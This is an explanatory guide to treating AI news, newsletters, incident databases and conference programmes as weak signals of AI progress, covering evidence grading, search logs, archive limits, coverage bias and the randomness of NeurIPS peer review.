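# Using news and conference coverage as weak signals of AI development, and grading the strength of the evidence

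## What weak signals are and how AI developments become news

People outside AI companies learn most of what they know about new AI systems from news reports, newsletters and conferences. Reading that coverage for early signs of change is a kind of horizon scanning, the organised search across many sources for hints of what may be coming. Each hint is a weak signal, meaning an early, incomplete sign that does not by itself show that a change is happening. The idea comes from business planning in the 1970s. It carries over to AI, with the large complication that much of the coverage starts with someone who gains from it.

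A Reuters story published on 22 November 2023, "OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say", by Anna Tong, Jeffrey Dastin and Krystal Hu, shows the difficulty. Days earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to take him back. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. One source said that a model from a project called Q* could solve certain mathematics problems at a grade-school level. The reporters had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities. The Verge soon cited a source who denied that the board ever received such a letter.

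The story's strength as evidence depends on the claim. It is decent support for "OpenAI has a project called Q* that excites some of its staff", since one source added that the company had acknowledged the project in a message to employees. It is poor support for "the board dismissed Altman because of Q*", which another report contradicts. It is hardly any support for "machines will soon outdo people at most intellectual work". An evidence grade rates how well one item supports one stated claim, so the same item needs a new grade for each claim.

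### Weak and strong signals

The management theorist Igor Ansoff introduced the concept of weak signals after the Arab oil embargo. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he noted that when sudden changes overtook large companies from the early 1950s onward, observers blamed a lack of modern forecasting and planning systems. But by the 1970s, most of the firms that the oil crisis surprised had such systems. Their forecasts extended past trends, which gave no indication of an embargo.

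Ansoff argued that a firm that waits for information good enough to plan on will meet one crisis after another unprepared, because it may have no time left to respond. But if it acts on vague information, it cannot plan thoroughly. He proposed that firms strengthen their response as they learn more. At first, managers sense only that something may disrupt their business. They then learn where the threat comes from, what shape it has, which responses are open to them, and finally what those responses would achieve. Early on, they should watch and perhaps take inexpensive steps that keep their options open. They can wait to commit fully until the signal is strong.

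In 1982 Ansoff, Kirsch and Roventa described a weak signal as an early sign of a change that will probably matter a great deal, but whose impact is still too unclear for anyone to measure it or prepare a specific response. *Revisiting Ansoff’s weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025) reviewed 116 papers that build on this idea and found that its meaning is still disputed, partly over whether the weakness is in the world or in the observer.

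The most useful definition of a weak signal comes from van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*. They selected 152 papers, found descriptions of weak signals in 68 of them, and noted that the most popular description appeared only five times. After grouping the keywords statistically, they defined a signal as weak to the extent that it lies far from the perceiver's existing frame of reference. A strong signal is one that an organisation already looks for and can act on at once. Their example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who saw a video of Apple's 2007 iPhone launch and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. The video was clear, but he did not know about the subscription model that would bring the phone into wide use.

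How surprising AI news seems depends a good deal on how closely the reader follows the research. In May 2023, six months before the Reuters story about Q*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a preprint (a research paper made public before or without peer review) about judging a model's mathematical solutions one line at a time. Someone who had read it could connect the Q* rumour to this earlier work, but most readers had no such context.

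Sitra's *Weak signals from the future* (2025), a guide from the Finnish innovation fund, usefully limits the term "weak signal" to things that have already happened, however odd or ridiculous they look. By that definition, a chief executive's prediction about 2030 is a sign of what the executive believes, or wants investors to believe, but not a weak signal of the predicted development.

### Who scans the horizon

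Many organisations do this professionally. *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on 129 exercises run from 2020 to 2025 by bodies ranging from single government units to international initiatives. *Scan of scans*, a project at the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, contributed 64 openly available technology scans to the paper. Practice varies widely across the exercises, and some now use AI for the analysis. The OECD counts interpreting early signals among the unsolved difficulties.

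Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory from issue-centred scanning. Exploratory scanners look for anything new. Issue-centred scanners already have a suspicion and collect further signals to confirm or reject it. For example, someone who came across Q* while browsing the news was doing exploratory scanning. If they searched a month later for other signs of models that reason better, they were doing issue-centred scanning.

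Conservation scientists have one of the longer records of looking for weak signals. Each year about 25 experts read widely, and each submits two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important. They score all the issues anonymously and draw up a shortlist. They usually assign each shortlisted issue to people who don't specialize in it, in the hope that they have fewer preconceptions. After investigating the issues, the experts meet to debate them and score them again to choose the final 15. Wintle and colleagues report from experience that participants still drift towards important topics that everybody already knows.

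### From laboratory to headline

Outsiders learn of an AI development through a series of people, each of whom passes on part of it, so it is easier to miss than an oil embargo that has already begun.

An AI development begins as an internal result, which staff see alongside the attempts that failed. Outsiders see neither at this stage, and the failures usually never become public. More information is lost here than at any later step on the way to the news, because a reader who hears only about the runs that worked cannot tell how often such runs work.

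Developers then test and use the model internally, often for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, staff and invited testers knew what the model could do, while public debate was still about older systems. Companies spend some of this time on safety testing, but staying quiet also helps them protect a lead over competitors.

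Then the company publishes a preprint, releases a product, or does both. Lightman and colleagues explained their method, released about 800,000 human judgements of individual solution steps, and reported that their best system solved 78% of a sample of problems from a standard mathematics test. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and that press reports traced back to Q*. Customers could try it, but OpenAI did not disclose how to build it and even hid the model's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A product therefore lets outsiders test what a system does without learning how it works, while a preprint may explain a method that nobody ends up using. Publicity brings researchers citations and job offers, and brings companies customers and investors, so both have reason to choose comparisons that flatter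 them.

Press reports are written quickly and kept short, so they tend to leave out the conditions of a test, the number of attempts and the system used for comparison, and to add a dramatic story. In 2017, researchers at Facebook had chatbots bargain with each other and noticed that the bots drifted from English into a garbled shorthand, because nothing in the training rewarded readable sentences. The researchers changed the set-up to keep the bots to English. By the end of July, newspapers were describing robots that had invented their own language and engineers who had to shut them down. Outlets gain readers from such stories, and sources have their own purposes too. Those who spoke to Reuters about Q* did so within days of a fight over who should run OpenAI.

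Newsletters can restore some of the context that press reports cut. Two days after the Reuters story, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, published a guess at what Q* was. He based it on public research, including work on scoring individual reasoning steps. His post gave useful context but no new facts about what had happened inside OpenAI. If several reports rest on the same primary source (the document or person that a report draws on), a careful reader counts them as one piece of evidence. Newsletter writers also have an incentive to sound certain, because a confident guess probably attracts more subscribers than an admission that nobody outside the company knows.

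Conferences usually present research well after it first becomes public. Lightman and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main meetings in machine learning, in May 2024, almost a year after the preprint. By then reviewers had examined it and an audience could question the authors, so the evidence was stronger, though the result was no longer new. Companies send people to speak at these meetings partly to recruit.

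Developments do not always become public in this order. The press reported on Q*, an internal result, nearly ten months before there was a product. In January 2025, a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a preprint that described in detail how to train a model of that kind.

### Base rates, likelihood ratios and Brier scores

Three numbers help keep a headline in proportion. The first is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, before anyone considers a particular report. The conservation scans offer a rare example. Sutherland and colleagues reviewed the 15 issues on the 2009 list about a decade later, and Wintle and colleagues summarise the results. Five issues had clearly grown in importance, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had little effect. The base rate for an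 issue on such a list becoming clearly more important within about ten years is therefore 5 in 15, or about 33%. This figure is rough because it comes from one list, and the review was not fully independent because Sutherland had pioneered the scans.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a story about a secret breakthrough would appear in 30 of 100 cases where a laboratory has one, and in 10 of 100 cases where it has none. The ratio is 3. Publicity lowers the ratio by making such stories more common when there is no breakthrough. If a company would announce a major advance every quarter whether or not it had made one, its announcement has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change a forecast.

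The Brier score measures how accurate forecasts were. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, so a forecaster who overreacts to headlines gets a worse score.

### Looking before the evidence is in

Evidence-based policy calls for a solid body of evidence before anyone acts, but horizon scanners look for issues that do not have one yet. The futures researcher Schultz, whom Wintle and colleagues cite, called this a conceptual contradiction. Scanners cannot do their job if they wait for good evidence, so a minister who acts on their findings has to act without it.

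Scanning for weak signals also has no track record that settles whether it works. Wintle and colleagues write that nobody has tested how effectively scans inform policy and research. Venugopal found no long-term study that followed organisations as they detected weak signals, acted on them and checked whether they had benefited. Most published detections are retrospective, and warning signs are easy to find once the outcome is known. The same doubt applies to Q*, which people remember partly because a product followed.

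But waiting also has drawbacks. In a 2010 survey of global conservation organisations, 77% had not heard of microplastics, which the scan had listed the year before.

A weak signal should direct attention before it moves a forecast. This is close to Ansoff's own view. Looking into a signal takes fairly little effort and can turn up the missing evidence. OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out a procedure that starts with scanning and moves on to structured analysis. OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) pairs early intelligence with policy experiments, which test an idea before a government commits to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a case where this approach worked. An Australian biosecurity system that collects news and other public material picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France.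 The report prompted further inquiry, which showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. On that evidence, Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

Strictly speaking, the reply overstates things a little, because a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should change a probability at once. But nobody knows whether a fresh rumour's ratio is 3 or barely above 1, and until somebody finds out, the rumour justifies a small change at most. A reader of the Reuters story in November 2023 could reasonably have left any long-range forecast about AI almost unchanged, written down what should appear within a year if the sources were right, and set a date to look again. The list might have included a product much better at mathematics, or rival laboratories publishing on the same methods.

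## Choosing indicators and searching news archives and newsletters

Anyone who plans to search the news again in a year has to decide now what to look for. A question such as "Are news publishers shutting AI companies out?" is too general to guide the search, because almost every story about a newspaper and a chatbot seems relevant. The question still matters, because AI companies train their models largely on text from the web. They gather it with crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy pages, or take it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and gives the copies away. A publisher can ask a crawler to stay out by naming it in its site's robots.txt file.

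### From a question to a dated claim

A claim that anyone can check specifies a measure, its source, a threshold and a date. One possible source is *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry. In 2026 it showed that 41.3% of the sites it checks refused CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. A checkable claim based on it would be "On 31 December 2027, the IPTC tracker will show at least 50% of its sites refusing CCBot."

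The claim is narrower than the question. Publishers can also block crawlers at a firewall, which the tracker does not measure, or they can sue, or sell a licence. It is better to write several narrow claims than to stretch one. It also helps to settle in advance what happens if the tracker closes or its list of sites changes. (Cancelling the claim is usually the honest choice.)

The next step is to choose indicators, which are observable events that would be more likely if the claim were coming true. For example, a chain with hundreds of local papers might block CCBot in all its robots.txt files at once, or a web hosting company might turn on blocking by default. Some indicators should count against the claim. Publishers might sign licences and let crawlers back in, or decide that they lose too many readers by hiding from AI search tools. People tend to leave out this second kind, and then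 they count everything they find as support.

Angry columns about scraping belong on neither list. Columnists would write them about as often whether the share was heading for 50% or stuck at 42%, so the columns have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Missing news can also be an indicator. If the tracker is still below 44% in mid-2027, the claim will look doubtful, however many stories about blocking have appeared by then.

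### Searching, tracing and logging

Where to search depends on the indicator. Robots.txt files are public, so a searcher can read a newspaper chain's files directly instead of relying on press coverage. Trade publications cover licence deals, and courts publish filings.

Reporters often avoid the term a specialist would use, so a search needs several phrases. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) is about Common Crawl, but its headline doesn't include that name, "crawler" or "block". A reasonable list for this claim would include "CCBot", "Common Crawl", "AI crawlers", "scraping", "robots.txt", "opt out" and "web archive", as well as phrases for the opposite development, such as "licensing deal" or "lifts block".

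The searcher then traces each report to its primary source. The Bloomberg Law story is based on a letter that the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, sent to Common Crawl on 29 April 2026. According to the letter, 20 publishers had opted out, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. This strongly supports the claim that large American news organisations want to be out of the archive. It is only weak evidence for the 50% claim, because the 20 publishers may own many sites or few, and some may have been blocking CCBot for years.

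The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* looks similar but is less directly relevant, because it concerns the Internet Archive, a different organisation that preserves old web pages. It reports that 241 news sites in nine countries refuse at least one of the Archive's crawlers. The count comes from an analysis of the sites' robots.txt files by Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. USA Today Co. owns a large share of the sites, so the count represents far fewer than 241 separate decisions.

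A log keeps all this from dissolving into a general impression. Two entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Trade group writes to Common Crawl, 29 April 2026 | Count of sites refusing the Internet Archive's crawlers, 2026 |
| Report | Bloomberg Law, 30 April 2026 | The Next Web, 2026 |
| Primary source | The letter, which Bloomberg reviewed | Nieman Lab's analysis of robots.txt files |
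| Who gains from the story | Publishers, who want control or payment | Nobody obvious: Nieman Lab reports on the news business |
| Search words | "web archive" with "AI" | "Wayback Machine" with "blocking" |
| Bearing on the 50% claim | Slightly for | Hardly any: other crawlers |
| Note | Check how many of the 20 already refused CCBot | One owner holds many of the sites |

The best model for such a log is a working manual, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out rules for a public collection of cases in which AI reportedly did harm. Atherton and McGregor distinguish a report (a source document) from an incident (the event it describes), and attach every later report of the same event to the existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later opens an inquiry, the regulator's notice joins the first record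 because it concerns the same event. Logging by event lets a searcher avoid most double counting without extra work.

Several of their other rules carry over directly. Editors open the source and never work from a search-result snippet. They prefer a public primary document, such as a court filing, to a news story if an ordinary reader can access and understand it. They date a record by when the event happened, use the date of a lawsuit or first report only if they have to, and add a note when the choice is not obvious. They write "reportedly" or "allegedly" until a court, a regulator or the company has established the point. They also store the source's full text unaltered, which matters more now that hundreds of news sites block the Internet Archive, because a link saved today may no longer work in a year and there may be no archived copy.

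The log also needs a record of searches that found nothing, with the date, search terms and source, even though the guide's purpose doesn't require one. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether an expected indicator failed to appear or nobody looked for it.

### Open archives

Two large archives are free to search, and they suit different jobs.

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, monitors online news around the world almost as it appears, so it is the better choice for recent events. Sources disagree about how far back its article search goes. The GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts* (2017) describes a window covering the last three months, and its *DOC 2.0 Updates* (2018) replaces this with a fixed start date of 1 January 2017. But *Data Sources*, an independent guide to GDELT, lists a rolling three-month window, with at most 250 articles per search.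 Before reading anything into an empty result, a searcher can run a query whose answer is known, such as the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. A search that returns exactly 250 articles has almost certainly hit the limit and can be split into shorter periods.

The other archive goes back further. Common Crawl has released copies of news pages since 2016, but the files are too large for most people to handle. In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) cleaned the text and built an index that finds any exact phrase among 1.36 billion articles in a fraction of a second. Researchers can use the index to look for where a phrase or statistic first appeared, which is often the fastest way to a primary source. The release stops in April 2026 and the team plans one update a year, so it doesn't cover this month's news.

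Lazzaroni and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the archive. Common Crawl finds articles through the machine-readable feeds and site maps that publishers provide, which favours outlets that maintain them. Text behind a paywall is missing, including much of the original reporting on AI companies. The mix of languages is also poorly suited to tracking AI, since the index holds fewer articles in Mandarin than in Romanian.

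The archive is also shrinking. *INFINI-NEWS Corpus*, the page that accompanies the data, lists 201.9 million articles for 2022 and 120.3 million for 2025, a fall of 40%. The decline began around the middle of 2023, when many publishers added CCBot to their robots.txt files. Lazzaroni and colleagues note the timing but don't claim to have proved the cause. In raw counts, a subject that kept the same share of the news would appear to lose 40% of its coverage over those three years. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for the archive's size but not for the loss of particular outlets. If the 50% claim comes true, the archive will become less useful for checking such claims.

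### Incident databases

Incident databases save the searcher some work because they group news reports by event. The AI Incident Database had collected 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its editors accept a case only if a specific event involved actual or narrowly avoided harm that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system. They normally leave out forecasts, failures on tests and ordinary outages, so the collection is useful for claims about harm but nearly useless for claims about what AI can do. The editors say they record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

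The OECD runs a broader monitor that lists hazards as well as incidents. Hazards are events that could plausibly lead to harm, such as a warning about giving an AI product broad access to personal data. An AI system writes the summaries and classifications, and the site labels them as AI-generated. They are adequate for finding a story but not for describing it.

Comparing totals across the two collections is unreliable. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that people in the field had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident by July 2025. Both collections also reflect what the press tends to cover. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report criticism that the AI Incident Database's dependence on media reports limits what anyone can learn from it. The database misses harms that no journalist hears about or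 that happen in workplaces nobody covers.

This matters most when someone infers a trend from the totals. TIME reported that AI incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, which compounds to more than double, and added that the rise partly reflects more media coverage. Nobody knows how much of the rise that explains, but coverage of AI grew sharply in those years, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The figure is good evidence that reported harms increased, but much weaker evidence that actual harms did.

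### Newsletters

Newsletter writers read more than most people have time for and leave most of it out. They choose what to include using their own judgement, so it helps to know who they are and what they want.

Jack Clark's *Import AI* summarises recent research papers and explains why Clark thinks they matter. It is useful for finding preprints that the general press ignores, but has less on contracts, prices and adoption. Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He knows what researchers at a leading laboratory find interesting, but he also has a financial and reputational stake in the public believing that AI is advancing fast and needs careful developers.

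Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with very long weekly AI issues. They collect announcements, papers and arguments from social media, with extensive quotations and his commentary. The quotations are the most useful part for a searcher because they usually link directly to the original. But much of the material comes from a fairly small circle of English-speaking people who post a lot. Mowshowitz has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, and his choice of items and tone reflect that view.

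*ChinaTalk*, founded by the analyst Jordan Schneider, covers Chinese technology and American policy towards it, often drawing on Chinese-language documents and interviews. It covers some of what the archives miss, but comparatively little of what happens inside American laboratories. Many of its readers work in or around government, so it benefits when China's AI industry looks important to Washington.

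All these writers believe that AI is a very big deal, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is. It makes sense to add a newsletter by people who doubt it, such as *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The item to log from any newsletter is the document that the writer links to.

### Events, volume and wording

A searcher can use an archive to find out whether a particular thing happened, whether reporters are writing more about a subject, or whether they have begun to describe it differently. Each question needs different evidence, and confusing them leads to many mistaken claims about trends.

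The number of articles hardly matters when checking whether a single event happened. A court filing settles whether a publisher sued, but even 300 articles could report a lawsuit that nobody filed. For such events, the archive is useful for finding the original document.

Changes in the number of articles on a subject are harder to interpret, because the total amount of AI coverage changes too. Suppose a search for AI-designed drugs finds 200 articles in one year and 600 in the next, while the number of articles about AI of any kind grows from 10,000 to 40,000. Coverage of the subject has tripled, but its share of AI coverage has fallen from 2% to 1.5%. It would have needed 800 articles in the second year to keep its 2% share.

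Whether that counts as a rise or a fall depends on the claim. If the claim is that the drugs are gaining ground within the AI field, the share of AI coverage is the better measure, and it fell. If the claim is that the general public hears about them more often, the share of all news is the better measure. If the archive holds 20 million articles in each year, that share tripled, from 10 articles per million to 30. A searcher should choose the denominator before seeing the numbers, since one of them will nearly always support the answer the searcher prefers.

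The 600 matches also need a closer look. If 350 of them are near-copies of one news-agency story about one company's announcement, they amount to a single event, and about 250 other articles remain. The Graz archive keeps duplicates on purpose so that others can study how stories spread. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* (2026), written by one of the archive's builders, warns that the archive counts words, so a term that appears twice in an article counts twice. Its dates show when the crawler visited, which is usually in the month of publication but sometimes later. Reading 50 of the matches takes about an hour and gives a fair idea of how many are about the subject.

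Even a real increase in coverage shows only that attention has increased. The cause may be more drugs, one persuasive chief executive, or an editor who has just hired a health reporter.

Changes in wording can mislead a search that uses only one term. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) follows English and Spanish news from 2019 to 2024 and describes how "big data" declined while "AI" took over. Someone who tracked only "big data" would have seen an apparent collapse of interest in large-scale data analysis, when journalists had largely begun to call it something else. Charting the old and new terms together and reading some articles from the changeover helps avoid this mistake.

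But a change in wording can also be the signal. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) describes an index of "AI anxiety" that measures how far newspapers present AI as an autonomous and opaque kind of alien, and applies it to 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, from before and after ChatGPT's release. Because such an index tracks how journalists write, it can support a claim about the public mood, with some caution, but provides almost no evidence about the systems themselves. Software can now search millions of articles for such shifts, with mixed success.

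### What drives the coverage

Every reading of an archive depends on why journalists wrote the articles in it, and researchers have studied that for AI in some detail.

The best-known figures come from *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues, which examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nielsen later summarised the results in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writing that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as universities did.

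The second figure also shows why it helps to trace a number to its original source. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), the press release for the same factsheet, says that a third of *articles* relied on industry sources, which is different from a third of sources coming from industry. When journalists quote several people per article, a third of the sources can come from industry while well over a third of the articles quote somebody from industry. The factsheet's abstract describes the origin of sources, which fits Nielsen's version, so the press release is mistaken even though a partner institution wrote it on the day of publication.

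Nielsen reviews other research with similar findings. A Canadian team found that journalists in Canada treated AI more as business news than as science and quoted few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies, most of which described the coverage as largely positive and economic in outlook.

Part of the explanation is that companies keep launching products. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow News for *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that coverage lacks follow-up on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. By the time anyone could answer those questions, reporters have usually moved on. Archives therefore hold many launch announcements but few reports of outcomes, so finding no article that says a much-announced product failed is very little evidence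 that it succeeded.

Later studies complicate the picture. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles with AI as their central topic, published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained graduate students coded each article for, among other things, whether benefits or costs dominated, whom the journalist cited, and whether the language was grandiose or disappointed. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment about broken ones, though disappointment was the more common of the two. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses.

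The most useful result is that articles were more often positive when they relied on sources invested in the AI product under discussion. Of the 52 articles that cited only invested sources, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 46% of those that cited both invested and other sources, and 12% of the 41 that cited no invested sources. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as invested when they discussed systems they had built themselves, which is sensible because academics seeking grants also have a reason to promote their prototypes.

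This does not show that the sources caused the tone. The subject may well determine both, since a reporter covering a product launch calls the company and one covering a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match calls a lawyer. The newspaper also mattered. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% of those in *The New York Times* still stressed costs, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*. A searcher can still use the pattern without knowing its cause. If everyone quoted in an article has a stake in the product, the article is likely to be favourable whether or not the product is any good.

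In a *Digital Journalism* article, João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They too found less hype than critics of the press had led them to expect. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, the papers covered AI as a struggle among companies, governments, experts and citizens, with an uncertain outcome. The journalists rarely doubted that AI would transform society one way or another, which Magalhães argues also serves the large technology companies. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, draw the same point from the study and compare it with work on Chinese coverage of ChatGPT, where reporters at commercial outlets repeatedly turned to technology companies and executives.

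These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies examined different things. The British team looked at what prompted an article and whose views it included, while the later researchers looked mainly at how journalists wrote. An article prompted by a press release can still be sober. The studies also define hype differently. Vicsek and colleagues count a period as hype only if the language is grandiose and coverage is growing. A dry article that repeats a vendor's unsupported accuracy figure does not meet that definition, though it is the kind of article that misleads forecasters.

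The periods differ even more. AI coverage in the three American papers peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023. The 208 articles come from the low period in between, when a reporter could make a good story out of the fall of IBM's Watson. The British sample comes from the rise before the peak. Only the study by Magalhães and Smit includes coverage from after the launch of ChatGPT, and it includes less than a year of it. Both later studies also chose prestigious newspapers, which are probably more careful than the average website that rewrites announcements. None of these studies shows how outlets cover AI in 2026. They do give good reason to check who prompted a story and who is quoted in it, and weaker reason to assume that its tone is overexcited.

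### Can a reader rely on headlines and attributions?

Most people who follow AI will skim the news rather than search it, and people who work on AI safety have argued about how useful skimming is. The case for skimming starts by defining news strictly as something that was not public before. A headline usually contains the new part, and some aggregators, such as Techmeme, rewrite headlines to emphasize it. Journalists hate printing corrections, so under pressure they tend to be vague rather than wrong. They also negotiate with anonymous sources for the most informative description the source will accept, because it makes the story more credible. A reader can therefore infer from the attribution what somebody probably told the reporter, even if the reporter did not fully understand it.

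For example, a *Financial Times* story from February 2025 reported that OpenAI's chief executive and other board members were considering extra voting power for the company's non-profit parent, citing people with direct knowledge of the discussions. This is decent evidence that the board was discussing such a plan, but only weak evidence that it would adopt one. OpenAI did announce in May that the non-profit would stay in control, but readers in February had no good reason to be confident that it would.

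The method can also be too generous. In late 2024 *The Information* reported that Google staff were trying to make up for slowing progress by tuning hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns. Engineers laughed, because everyone who trains models has always done that. The charitable reading is that an engineer told the reporter the team was rechecking its earlier tuning for gains it had missed, which would be mildly interesting. That may be right, but it is the reader's guess, and a log should record it separately from what the article says.

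One serious objection is that what people talk about is a poor guide to what matters, and that most of what they say is noise. The British figures partly support this, because a press that follows product announcements will not cover developments in order of importance. The objection is stronger against inferring trends from headlines than against using them to learn about single events.

Fast news also leaves readers too sure of themselves. In February 2025 Axios reported on planned dismissals of recently hired staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have gutted the US AI Safety Institute housed there. Some readers concluded that the institute was finished, while better-informed people put its chances of survival at about even. Many of the staff did lose their jobs, but the institute still existed a month later. In June the government renamed it and changed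 its mission. Defenders of skimming answer that people who had seen the report were still better off than people who had not. That is true for judging whether the institute was in danger, but the headline made readers worse at judging whether it would close.

Sceptics also say that nobody needs to know any of this a few days early, because a weekly newsletter will cover whatever was important. That seems correct for a forecast about next year, but it is wrong for someone who could act on the news that week, such as an official's adviser or an organisation with staff at the institute.

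On balance, the advice about attributions holds up well, and it fits what Vicsek and colleagues found about who gets quoted. Headlines are useful for deciding what to open, but a headline alone should not change a forecast. Both sides argued mostly from anecdotes, though. One sceptic suggested a better test, checking how a typical sample of one outlet's stories had turned out, but admitted that it was more effort than the argument was worth. Anyone who has kept a log for a year already has a sample to use for this test.

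## Reading conference programmes and conference coverage

Conference programmes are a useful second place to look for weak signals, after news archives, because researchers rather than journalists decide what is worth including. AI researchers publish at conferences more than in journals, and an accepted paper can establish a researcher's career. The three main machine-learning meetings are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July, and the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), in December.

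### How papers get in

Authors submit a full paper without their names on it. Three or more reviewers usually score it, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss it. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then recommends a decision, and senior chairs compare decisions across the conference. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the area chairs' judgement largely determines the programme. Most accepted papers become posters. The chairs pick a few as "spotlights" and fewer still as "orals", which include a talk.

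In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS chairs acknowledge weak points in the process. They accepted some papers the reviewers disliked because an area chair argued for them, and rejected others with high scores. Growth had forced them to recruit more first-time area chairs, and new topics had arrived faster than people qualified to judge them. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private.

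NeurIPS publishes its total number of submissions, but rejected papers stay private unless their authors choose to make them public. Outsiders can therefore count subjects only among the accepted papers, so their counts partly reflect reviewers' tastes.

### How much is luck

NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 the programme chairs sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted list. (With so few acceptances, the overlap could really be anywhere from about 38% to 62%.)

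By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more random. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the 2014 experiment. They duplicated a random tenth of the papers and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs, who did not know about the other copy. The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers analysed, or 23.0%. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The actual rate was lower, but closer to that figure than to zero. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Reviewing was about as random as in 2014, so the growth in submissions had not visibly made it worse.

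The two committees agreed much less on orals and spotlights. One chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common, which is just 8% better than chance. Chairs choose these papers partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is largely a matter of taste.

The 23% probably overstates real disagreement. In a follow-up survey, the chairs involved called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues count such near misses as agreement, the figure falls to 16%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper, which may have made the two committees disagree more often.

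Cortes and Lawrence looked for the cause in the 2014 scores. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: an assessment that all the paper's reviewers share, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for generosity, the shared assessment explains about half of the variation in scores (1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27)), and personal opinion explains the other half.

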